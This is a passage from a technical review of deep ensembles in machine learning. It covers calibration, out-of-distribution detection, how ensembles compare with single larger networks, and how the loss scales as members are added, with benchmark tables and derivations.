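| Dropout | 0.349 | 3.4% | 17.4% | 0.754 | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | – |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.416 | 13.6% | 29.2% | 0.723 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Variational, last layer | 0.431 | 13.5% | 27.5% | 0.766 | 10.6% | 14.8% |
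| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 0.667 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The ensembles had the best Brier scores on both datasets. Their advantage in calibration was largest under severe corruption. On CIFAR-10, dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble at the median, but much worse at the upper quartile. Variational inference has no ImageNet result because Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on large datasets.

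Temperature scaling helped most when the images had changed little, as expected, since it is fitted to clean data. On the advertising data it made the predictions worse, raising the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391.

Other methods sometimes outperformed the ensembles. Variational inference was the best method on strongly shifted MNIST digits, although it was the least accurate on ordinary ones. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once random values replaced more than 60% of the categorical features. The ensembles did best on the bacterial DNA test, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

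The methods that Ovadia and colleagues compared needed different amounts of computation and storage. Ten networks take ten times as much training and storage as one, whereas temperature scaling adds almost nothing to either. Dropout requires only one trained network, but on the photographs it averaged 128 predictions for each new image, so it needed more computation per image than the ensemble. They also found that five networks gave most of the benefit, although results kept improving up to 50.

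One experiment tested whether the ensembles did better simply because they were bigger, by training single networks with twice as many filters per layer. These did no better than the original networks under medium or severe corruption. But doubling the filters gives a layer only about four times as many weights, compared with ten times for the ensemble, so the experiment does not rule out that a larger single network could have matched the ensemble.

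### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Ensembles still do well in recent comparisons, but some methods that need only one network now come close. Two of these methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the training data:

- The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how far each layer can distort distances, so that an input unlike the training data should stay far away in the network's internal features. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, which becomes less certain with distance.
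- Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the internal features of the training data. It treats a new input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under that mixture.

Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles high for both calibration and detection of out-of-distribution data. They rate DDU and similar methods medium to high for calibration and high for detection, SNGP medium to high for both, and dropout medium for both. The last-layer Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian posterior to the last layer of an already trained network, gets a medium rating for calibration and a low one for detection.

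These ratings are judgements drawn from studies with different networks and datasets, so small differences between ratings mean little. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that distance-based methods depend heavily on the architecture and training settings. They recommend comparing methods at matched computation, because much of the ensembles' apparent advantage comes with M times the training computation. Until someone does this across many tasks, it remains unproven that ensembles beat other methods given equal computation.

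Ensembles still improve large modern networks. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained three vision transformers, each pretrained and fine-tuned with different seeds. Averaging their predictions raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2% and reduced the NLL from 0.71 to 0.65. They also tested ensembles of four networks that label every pixel of a driving scene. These scored best on accuracy and on most measures of out-of-distribution detection, but their calibration error was 1.58%, compared with 0.51% for a single network.

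Deep ensembles have also done well in scientific applications, with some exceptions. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (Fan, Gagne and colleagues, 2025) used satellite images to predict whether storms would form within the next hour. Of the five methods added to a standard network, a deep ensemble with dropout gave the most skilful and best calibrated forecasts, but it generalised worse than the standard network in some clear or cloudy regions where no storm formed. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared uncertainty methods for networks that model turbulence. Deep ensembles had the best NLL, though variational inference made smaller errors on part of the input range.

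A method's rank also depends on what its uncertainty estimates are used for. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, SNGP, DDU and a last-layer Laplace approximation. Their main measure was regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss on an input exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Calculating regret requires the true probabilities, which they estimated from images labelled by many people, including CIFAR-10 test images with about fifty labels each.

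On that dataset, the methods' ranking at identifying high regret was almost unrelated to their ranking at detecting unfamiliar images. The rank correlation was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. The rank correlation between identifying high regret and choosing which images to label next was also 0.18. Random variation between runs does not explain these low correlations, since two seeds of the regret test ranked the methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93.

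Paplhám and colleagues explain that the tasks require different quantities. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is in the two data sources, regardless of whether the model predicts it correctly. The best input to label is the one whose label would most improve predictions on other inputs. On seven other image datasets, even labelling the images with the highest true regret was generally no better than labelling images at random, and often worse. A method that is very good at spotting house numbers among CIFAR-10 images may therefore be a poor guide to where its own predictions could improve.

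### Averaging makes predictions less confident

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, argued that ensembling does not inherently improve calibration. Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence, which improves calibration when the members are overconfident but makes the ensemble underconfident when they are already calibrated.

Suppose two classifiers distinguish cats from dogs, and each has learned to use a different clue. The animal is a cat 90% of the time when both clues point to a cat, 50% when they conflict, and 10% when both point to a dog. The four combinations of clues are equally common. A classifier that uses only its own clue should therefore assign a probability of $(0.9+0.5)/2 = 0.7$ to cat when its clue points to a cat, and 0.3 when it points to a dog. The table shows what happens if both classifiers do this, and if both are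 overconfident and assign 0.9 and 0.1 instead.

| Clues | True frequency of cats | Average of calibrated members | Average of overconfident members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both point to a cat | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| They conflict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both point to a dog | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Averaging makes the ensemble of overconfident members perfectly calibrated but the ensemble of calibrated members underconfident. When two calibrated members both assign a probability of 0.7 to the same class for different reasons, their combined evidence supports a higher probability, but averaging leaves it at 0.7.

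Rahaman and Thiery prove the general result for two classes. Code the outcome $y$ as 1 or 0, and let $p$ be the predicted probability of 1. They measure confidence by

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\big]$$

This is the squared error a model makes minus the squared error it would expect if its own probabilities were right. It is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an equally weighted ensemble,

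$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{DC}(p_m) \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_m(p_m)\big]$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction and $\mathrm{Var}_m$ is the variance across members. The more the members disagree, the more averaging lowers confidence. In the example, the calibrated members predict 0.7 and 0.3 on half of the inputs, where their variance is 0.04. The average variance over all inputs is 0.02, so the ensemble's score is −0.04.

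Rahaman and Thiery combine the predictions first and then calibrate, by fitting one temperature to the averaged probabilities on validation data. In the example, a temperature of 0.39 turns 0.7 into 0.9, leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.3 into 0.1, which makes the ensemble perfectly calibrated. In every experiment they needed a temperature below 1, which makes a model more confident. Applying a shared temperature to the members, chosen so that their average is calibrated, worked about as well. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also concludes, from a theoretical analysis, that calibration should target the ensemble's prediction.

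The effect was large on CIFAR-100, with networks trained on the full dataset:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single network, calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of calibrated members | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, calibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

A single network with temperature scaling was better calibrated than any of the ensembles, but the ensembles were more accurate and had a much lower NLL. The fairest comparison is between a calibrated network and a calibrated ensemble, where the ensemble's NLL advantage is about a quarter smaller, at 0.30 instead of 0.39.

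Modern training methods can make the problem worse. Mixup, a popular technique, trains networks on blends of two images and their labels, which tends to make them underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained such networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on noisy images. The calibration error was 6.6% for a single network, 15.1% for the plain ensemble, and 1.7% for the ensemble calibrated after averaging.

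The vision transformers that Lafage and colleagues trained follow the same pattern. The single network was already well calibrated, with an error of 0.01. Averaging three networks raised the error to 0.03, and temperature scaling brought it back to 0.01. Scaling both models also reduced the ensemble's advantage in detecting very different images from 1.3 to 0.7 points of area under the ROC curve. The lower confidence that hurts calibration on familiar images can therefore help detect unfamiliar ones.

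Averaging the networks' predictions lowers their confidence, which helps explain the 2019 benchmark results. Networks generally became more overconfident as the corruption grew, so averaging had more overconfidence to correct. On the mildest quarter of CIFAR-10 corruptions, both dropout and temperature scaling were better calibrated than the ensemble.

### Whether disagreement adds anything

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether an ensemble has any advantage over a single network that predicts equally well. The usual argument for ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which provides a warning signal that a single network lacks.

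They measure the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ over $K$ classes by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$. This is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally probable. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k})}_{\text{diversity}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}$$

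For example, if two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and "dog" the rest, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance is 0.04 for each class, so diversity is 0.08. Adding the average uncertainty and the diversity gives 0.42, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction (0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog").

If diversity were a separate warning signal, it would be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones even when the members are equally uncertain about both. Abe and colleagues tested this with five-member ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted test sets included newly collected images of the same classes and artificially corrupted images.

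Diversity was higher on the shifted images overall, as earlier studies had found. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference was at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. The members disagreed more on shifted data because those data contained more images on which each member was already uncertain. By contrast, in a model that allows exact Bayesian inference, the variance stayed higher on shifted data after the same kind of control.

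Disagreement between members still increases the ensemble's total uncertainty on a shifted image. The test shows only that disagreement adds little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. The shifted images also belonged to the same classes as the training images, so the result may not extend to inputs from new classes, such as letters shown to a digit classifier.

### Four networks against one wider network

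Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a common 18-layer design, with WideResNet-18-4, a single wider network of the same depth. The ensemble and the single network had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on a newly collected test set.

For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set. Some correlation is inevitable because both gains are measured from the same ResNet-18, and an image it gets badly wrong leaves both alternatives room to improve. To account for this, they also compared pairs of equally good ensembles and pairs of equally good single networks, and found correlations about as high. The ensemble and the wide network therefore overlapped in which images they improved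 about as much as two ensembles would.

Diversity, or disagreement among the networks, equals the gain in Brier score from averaging their predictions. A wider network improves predictions on the same images that averaging does. This suggests that diversity is high where the current networks are too small, which need not be where training data are scarce.

Their last tests concerned robustness. Earlier researchers had found that a network's accuracy on familiar data closely predicts its accuracy on shifted data. A model is "effectively robust" if it does better on shifted data than this relationship predicts. Abe and colleagues plotted ensembles alongside 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, and the coefficients of the fitted lines differed by at most 1%. The ensembles also showed no clear advantage in NLL, Brier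 score or a squared measure of calibration error. Ensembles that mixed architectures did no better.

These results are consistent with the 2019 benchmark. Ensembles do better than single networks of the same design on both clean and corrupted images. According to Abe and colleagues, a single network that matches an ensemble on clean images should do about as well as the ensemble on corrupted ones.

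They accept that ensembling reliably improves a network on both familiar and shifted data, and that it is simple but takes a lot of computation. They also acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, as the failure of the double-width networks in 2019 illustrates. Their own comparison matched the models on performance, not on computation. They conclude that many users should choose based on practical considerations such as the budget for training and prediction.

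### Infinite ensembles and infinitely wide models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, looked for a mathematical reason behind these findings. They studied random-feature regression, which resembles a network with one hidden layer where training changes only the output weights:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i, x)$$

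Each $\phi(\omega_i, x)$ is a feature of the input, such as $\max(0, \omega_i \cdot x)$. The weights $\omega_i$ are random and fixed, and training changes only the $\theta_i$. The model is overparametrised if it has more features than training examples ($D > N$). Many choices of $\theta$ then fit the data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. Ensemble members differ only in their random features.

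As the number of features grows, the randomness averages out and the model approaches a fixed function:

$$h_\infty(x) = k(x, X)\,K^{-1}Y, \qquad k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\phi(\omega,x)\,\phi(\omega,x')\big]$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and outcomes and $K$ contains the values of $k$ for every pair of training inputs. Their Theorem 3.2 states that an infinite ensemble of finite models predicts exactly the same function, provided each member is overparametrised. In this setting, averaging endlessly many models achieves nothing that one infinitely wide model would not.

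The proof writes each feature's value at a new input as a linear combination of its values at the training inputs plus a remainder. The linear part gives $h_\infty(x)$ in every member, so members differ only through the remainder, and the proof requires the remainder's effect to average to zero. This is clear for Gaussian features, whose remainder has mean zero and is independent of everything else. Dern and colleagues state the result for a much wider class of features.

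A small example suggests that exact equality needs stronger conditions. It has one training input with outcome 1, and two equally common kinds of feature. One kind equals 1 at both the training input and the new input, and the other equals 2 at the training input and 0 at the new one. The infinitely wide model predicts $0.5/2.5 = 0.2$ at the new input. A model with two random features predicts 1, 0.2 or 0, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so an infinite ensemble of such models predicts 0.35. With 200 features per model, the ensemble predicts about 0.201. For non-Gaussian features, it is therefore safer to read the theorem as a close approximation when members have many more features than there are training examples. This reading fits a test by Dern and colleagues with six training points, in which the average of 10,000 models was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model.

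They also show that a small penalty on large weights changes little, because the gap it creates grows at most in proportion to the penalty. However, averaging models with fewer features than training examples has an effect similar to a penalty on large weights and can itself improve predictions. Lessons from older ensembles of simple models may therefore not apply to large networks.

### What the variance between members measures

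If the average member predicts $h_\infty(x)$, the variance between members is the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h(x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big]$$

The variance among the ensemble members' predictions measures how much the prediction would change if the model were made larger, which agrees with what Abe and colleagues observed in image classifiers. A large variance does not necessarily mean that the data are consistent with more than one answer.

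Gaussian features are a favourable special case. For them, Dern and colleagues derive

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h(x)\big) = r^2(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-N-1}$$

where $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with covariance $k$, and $\|h_\infty\|^2$ measures the complexity of the fitted function. The ensemble's variance then ranks inputs exactly as a Bayesian model would, but its size depends on the width of the members. With 12 training examples, going from 200 to 2,000 features divides the variance by more than ten, although the data are the same. With features of the form $\max(0, \omega \cdot x)$, even the ranking can differ substantially from the Bayesian one.

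The theory applies only partly to trained deep networks because random-feature models, unlike deep networks, do not learn their features. Dern and colleagues accept that such models cannot fully explain neural networks. Their experiments with small networks on housing data were consistent with the theory, as ensembles and larger single networks of equal total size made similar errors. But the agreement between ensembles and one large network depended less sharply on overparametrisation than it did for random features.

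Even an infinitely wide network cannot always replace an ensemble. In the very wide networks that He and colleagues analysed, part of each member's random starting function remains after training. Averaging infinitely many members removes this randomness, but widening a single network does not. In language-model experiments described later, ensembles also beat the projected limit of one larger model. The evidence from image classifiers is therefore a reason to try a larger network before assuming that an ensemble is necessary, but it does not prove that a larger network is always enough.

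## How predictions improve as members are added

An ensemble's NLL is never higher than the average NLL of its members. This bound only compares an ensemble of M members with a single network, but someone deciding whether to train a sixth network needs to compare six members with five.

### Why the expected loss cannot rise

Adding a member can't raise the expected loss if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average of predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. The NLL, the Brier score and squared error are all convex.

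Let $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{M+1}$ be the predictions of $M+1$ members for one input. Leave out member $j$ and average the rest:

$$\bar y_{-j} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m \ne j} \hat y_m$$

There are $M+1$ of these leave-one-out averages. Each member appears in $M$ of them, with weight $1/M$ each time, so their average is the prediction of the full ensemble. Convexity then gives

$$L(\bar y_{M+1}) = L\Big(\frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{j=1}^{M+1}\bar y_{-j}\Big) \le \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{j=1}^{M+1} L(\bar y_{-j})$$

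The members come from independent runs of the same procedure, so every leave-one-out ensemble has the same expected loss as any other ensemble of $M$. Taking expectations on both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\bar y_{M+1})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[L(\bar y_M)\big]$$

Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the correct class. Averaging the probabilities in each pair gives 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, with NLLs of 0.29, 0.51 and 0.80, which average 0.53. Averaging all three gives 0.60, with an NLL of 0.51.

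Mattei and Garreau (2023) give this proof in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* and credit the result to Marshall and Proschan (1965). The result holds for each input and label separately, so it holds for any test set, including out-of-distribution data. It also holds for averaged logits, because the NLL is convex in the logits.

The guarantee concerns the average over random seeds, so adding a particular member can still make predictions worse. In the example, adding the third member to the first two raises the NLL from 0.29 to 0.51. The members must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Mattei and Garreau give a counterexample in which the third member is a copy of the first. If each prediction has variance 1, the average of the first two has variance 0.5, and adding the copy raises it to 0.56.

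The proof does not cover the single Gaussian that usually replaces the mixture in regression. Suppose two members both predict the right value, one with a variance of 0.01 and the other with a variance of 1. Their average NLL is −0.23. The mixture has a better NLL of −0.79, but the single Gaussian has a variance of 0.505 and an NLL of 0.58, worse than the members' average. This may be why five networks did slightly worse than one on the naval propulsion data in 2017.

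### Why accuracy and calibration error can get worse

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, and this right-or-wrong score is not convex. Suppose each network independently has a 40% chance of labelling a photograph correctly, and all the networks that get it wrong choose the same class. A majority vote is then right 40% of the time with one network, 35% with three and 32% with five. For a photograph that each network has a 60% chance of labelling correctly, the figures are 60%, 65% and 68%. How adding networks changes accuracy on a test set depends on the balance between these two kinds of photograph.

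Mattei and Garreau prove a version of this for large ensembles. Under some technical conditions, the chance of a correct label eventually rises with M if an infinite ensemble would be right, and eventually falls if an infinite ensemble would rank the correct class last. They illustrate this with 443 images of skin lesions, which a network with dropout classified as melanoma or a harmless growth. As they averaged more dropout samples, the NLL fell steadily, but overall accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble classified correctly and fell on the others.

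The proof doesn't cover calibration error either, because calibration error can't be computed for a single example. In the earlier example, two classifiers that use different clues to tell cats from dogs each have a calibration error of zero, but their average has a calibration error of 10%. Averaging still lowers the expected NLL from 0.61 to 0.57.

### A constant plus b/M

The proof shows the direction of change but not its size. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) derived the rate at which the NLL changes in Proposition 1 of *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*.

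Let $p_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct class of one test example. Over random seeds, $p_m$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The members are independent, so their average $\bar p$ has the same mean and a variance of $\sigma^2/M$. Expanding the logarithm around $\mu$ gives

$$-\log \bar p = -\log\mu \;-\; \frac{\bar p-\mu}{\mu} \;+\; \frac{(\bar p-\mu)^2}{2\mu^2} \;-\; \dots$$

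In expectation the second term is zero, and the third is the variance of $\bar p$ divided by $2\mu^2$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{NLL}_M\big] = -\log\mu + \frac{b}{M} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{M^2}\right), \qquad b = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}$$

The last term contains all the terms that shrink at least as fast as $1/M^2$. The proof requires $p_m$ to stay above some positive minimum, so that the logarithm can't become arbitrarily large. Averaging over the test examples gives a curve of the same form.

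The constant $-\log\mu$ is the NLL of an infinite ensemble, including the errors that all members share. The coefficient $b$ is the variance of the members' probabilities divided by twice the square of their mean, so the same spread matters more when the correct class has a low probability. With a standard deviation of 0.1, $b$ is 0.006 if the mean is 0.9 and 0.125 if it is 0.2. Most of the gain from extra members therefore tends to come from examples that the networks predict poorly.

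The formula is accurate even for small ensembles if the members' predictions differ only moderately. If half of all networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.5, the formula predicts an NLL of 0.398 for one network, and the exact value is 0.399. The formula is inaccurate when some networks give the correct class a probability near zero. If the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it predicts 1.17 for one network, but the exact value is 2.31.

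A loss can approach its limit at the rate $b/M$ without falling each time a member is added. Mattei and Garreau give the example $1/M + (-1)^M/M^2$, which keeps going up and down as it approaches zero. The convexity proof rules out such increases for the NLL.

The expected squared error of an ensemble of M members is exactly a constant plus the variance between members divided by M. The Brier score is a sum of squared errors, so it follows the same law.

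### One to ten networks on ImageNet

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of one to ten Inception networks, a type of image classifier, on ImageNet. In the table, top-5 error is the percentage of images whose correct class was not among the five the ensemble rated most probable. The Brier scores are sums over the classes. The last column shows the curve $0.775 + 0.184/M$, which passes through the first two NLLs.

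| M | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) | Brier score | NLL | NLL from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17 | 6.13 | 0.317 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.46 | 5.27 | 0.294 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.71 | 4.96 | 0.286 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| 4 | 19.33 | 4.72 | 0.282 | 0.818 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 19.10 | 4.64 | 0.280 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| 6 | 18.99 | 4.53 | 0.278 | 0.803 | 0.806 |
| 7 | 18.86 | 4.49 | 0.277 | 0.797 | 0.801 |
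| 8 | 18.77 | 4.43 | 0.276 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| 9 | 18.73 | 4.37 | 0.276 | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 18.68 | 4.36 | 0.275 | 0.789 | 0.793 |

The curve models the NLL as $a + b/M$. The first two rows give $a + b = 0.959$ and $a + b/2 = 0.867$. Subtracting gives $b/2 = 0.092$, so $b = 0.184$ and $a = 0.775$. The curve predicts 0.793 for ten networks, and the measured value was 0.789.

Going from one network to ten lowered the NLL by 0.170, so the typical probability of the correct class rose from 38% to 45%. Adding the second network accounted for 54% of that improvement, and expanding from one network to five accounted for 88%. Going from five to ten lowered the NLL by only 0.020. Top-1 error fell in a similar pattern, although no theorem guarantees that it will.

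The measured NLLs fall slightly below the curve from M = 4 onwards, so the later members helped a little more than the first two rows suggested. A curve through the values for M = 5 and M = 10 would level off at about 0.769 instead of 0.775. The Brier score follows $0.271 + 0.046/M$ to within 0.001 in every row.

### Curves from larger pools of networks

Lobacheva and colleagues tested the law on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two kinds of image classifier, a 16-layer VGG network (15.3 million weights at its standard size) and a 28-layer WideResNet (36.8 million). They also varied the width of the layers to produce much smaller and larger networks, and tuned the training settings for each size.

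Measuring a smooth curve took many networks, because the NLL of a single ensemble depends on which seeds it contains. Lobacheva and colleagues trained a pool of at least 64 VGG networks or 12 WideResNets of each network size, with more for the smallest sizes. For each M, they split the pool into ensembles with no members in common and averaged their NLLs. They fitted curves only to averages over at least three ensembles, so the curve stops at M = 21 for a pool of 64 and at M = 4 for a pool of 12.

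They fitted the formula $c + bM^a$, where theory predicts $a = -1$ for large ensembles. The formula matched the measurements closely from M = 1 upwards, but the fitted exponent was usually slightly above −1, so the loss levelled off a little more slowly than $1/M$, as in the ImageNet table. They also found a close fit for published ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The evidence is weakest for the larger WideResNets, where the formula's three parameters were fitted to only four points.

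For WideResNets, $b$ became smaller as the networks grew, so larger networks gained less from averaging. Lobacheva and colleagues suspect that their largest networks needed stronger regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights), but wider networks may also make more similar predictions.

#### Temperature before or after averaging

Lobacheva and colleagues also fitted the formula to NLLs after temperature scaling. One can apply the temperature to each member before averaging or to the averaged probabilities, and they recommend applying it before averaging. Each member's adjusted probabilities are then another set of independent predictions, so both the convexity proof and the $b/M$ law still apply.

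If the temperature is applied after averaging the members' probabilities, the NLL can rise with M. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the correct one probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.909 and 0.75, and the members' average NLL is then 0.19. Averaging the original probabilities first gives 0.945, which the same temperature lowers to 0.806, for an NLL of 0.22. Averaging the adjusted probabilities instead gives 0.829, for an NLL slightly below 0.19.

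These rises appeared in many of their experiments when they held the temperature fixed at a high value. When they chose the best temperature for each ensemble, the two orders gave similar results, though applying temperature first was slightly better in most cases. The curve became irregular only for small networks trained without regularisation. In either order, one shared temperature should be chosen to minimise the ensemble's NLL, because Rahaman and Thiery found that averages of calibrated members were underconfident. Even large ensembles needed a fitted temperature.

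#### Predicting large ensembles from six networks

If the curve has a known shape, a few networks should be enough to predict how a large ensemble will perform. Lobacheva and colleagues took six networks of one size, measured the calibrated NLL of ensembles of one to four of them, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it to larger M. They repeated this with ten separate sets of VGG networks and five of WideResNets. The prediction error was typically 10 to 100 times smaller than the NLL.

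That is accurate enough to estimate how good a large ensemble will be, but it may not be accurate enough to decide whether to add a few more members. For an NLL of 0.8, an error of 1% is 0.008, which is 40% of the gain from increasing the ImageNet ensemble from five members to ten. An error of 10% would be four times that gain. The errors were about a tenth as large when Lobacheva and colleagues averaged the starting values over their full pools, but the prediction is of little use to someone who already has that many networks.

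### Several medium networks or one large one

A fixed amount of memory can hold one wide network or several thinner ones. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, compared these options while keeping the total number of weights constant. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so sixteen networks a quarter as wide take up as much memory as one full-width network.

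On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of sixteen thin WideResNets reached 82.52% accuracy, compared with 80.60% for a single standard WideResNet with the same total number of weights. Splitting a fixed budget of weights among several networks also helped on CIFAR-10, with VGG networks, and with Transformers that translated German into English. It didn't help for a few of the smallest budgets. As the budget grew, the best number of members increased, and the best size for each member increased and then levelled off. Results for calibrated NLL followed the same pattern, with the best number of members usually the same as for accuracy or slightly higher.

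Chirkova and colleagues explain this by diminishing returns. Very small networks make large errors that averaging cannot correct, so a single network works best when the total size is small. Widening an already large network helps little, while averaging several networks still reduces the random part of their errors. Training several networks one after another was moderately slower than training one network of the same total size. At the total size of four standard VGG networks, a pass through the training data took 64 seconds for four networks and 42 seconds for one, and prediction took 132 seconds for four and 111 seconds for one. Running the four networks in parallel would remove much of this difference.

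Lobacheva and colleagues use the fitted curves to search for the best split. They try 1, 2, 4, 8 and more networks within the budget, but train at most six at each step and predict the loss of larger ensembles. They stop when the predicted loss starts to rise, then train the remaining members of the chosen split. In most cases they chose the best split or a neighbouring one that was almost as good.

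Theory gives the opposite result for simpler models. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of random-feature models as Dern and colleagues. They proved that one large model always has a lower expected squared error than an ensemble that divides the same total number of features equally among several smaller models, provided that each option uses its best penalty on large weights. The calculation relies on a standard approximation for large models. It shows that enlarging a model reduces variance faster than adding members does, if the penalty is adjusted to keep the systematic error constant.

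Splitting the features among members barely increases the error as long as each member has many more features than there are training examples, because the error then depends mainly on the total number of features. This agrees with Dern and colleagues' findings. Splitting increases the error more once each member has fewer features than there are training examples.

The two sets of results are compatible because deep networks also learn their features and may overfit in ways that the usual settings do not prevent. Ruben and colleagues name both as possible reasons why an ensemble can beat one large network. Tuning experiments by Chirkova and colleagues give some support to the overfitting explanation. When they chose better regularisation for each size of image network, the best number of members fell, but it stayed above one for most budgets. The ensemble's advantage also remained after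 a second, more careful search for good settings.

Studies of language models also suggest that overfitting affects whether an ensemble beats a single larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most ensembles had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total size or training computation. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, when training text was limited, three models of 300 million weights beat the best result projected for a single well-regularised model, however large. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) explains that adding weights speeds up overfitting, while adding members usually reduces it.

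### Disagreement needs more members than the average does

An ensemble large enough for good average predictions can still be too small to measure disagreement on a single input. One problem is bias. The usual variance between members, $V_M$, divides by M, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_M] = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance over all the networks that training might produce. The estimate is too low because it measures distances from the members' average $\mu_*$, which is closer to them than the true mean is. On average, it is too low by a fifth with five members and by half with two. Dividing by $M-1$ instead removes the bias. In the earlier example of five members with means from 9 to 13, this raises the estimate from 2 to 2.5. Dividing by $M$ is still correct for the variance of the five-member mixture.

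Mutual information has a similar bias. It is always zero for one member, and its expected value rises with $M$. When the members differ only slightly, its expected value is roughly $(M-1)/M$ times the value it would approach with many members.

Random error is the larger problem, and no correction removes it. If the members' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the standard error of the unbiased variance, relative to the true variance, is

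$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}$$

This is 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members.

If the probability of the correct class has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 over random seeds, the average of five members has a standard error of 0.045, less than 6% of the mean. The variance estimated from the same five members is much less precise, with a standard error of about 71% of the true variance. Both standard errors shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$. By the $b/M$ formula, sampling error in the five-member average raises the expected NLL by only 0.0016 above that of an infinite ensemble. This increase shrinks faster, as $1/M$, because it depends on the square of the error in the average.

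The average also converges slowly if one measures its error against the spread between members. For Gaussian outputs, *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) bounds the probability that an ensemble's prediction differs from that of an infinite ensemble by more than a given amount. By this bound, 17 members are enough to keep the error below half of a member's standard deviation with 95% probability, and 66 are enough to keep it below a quarter.

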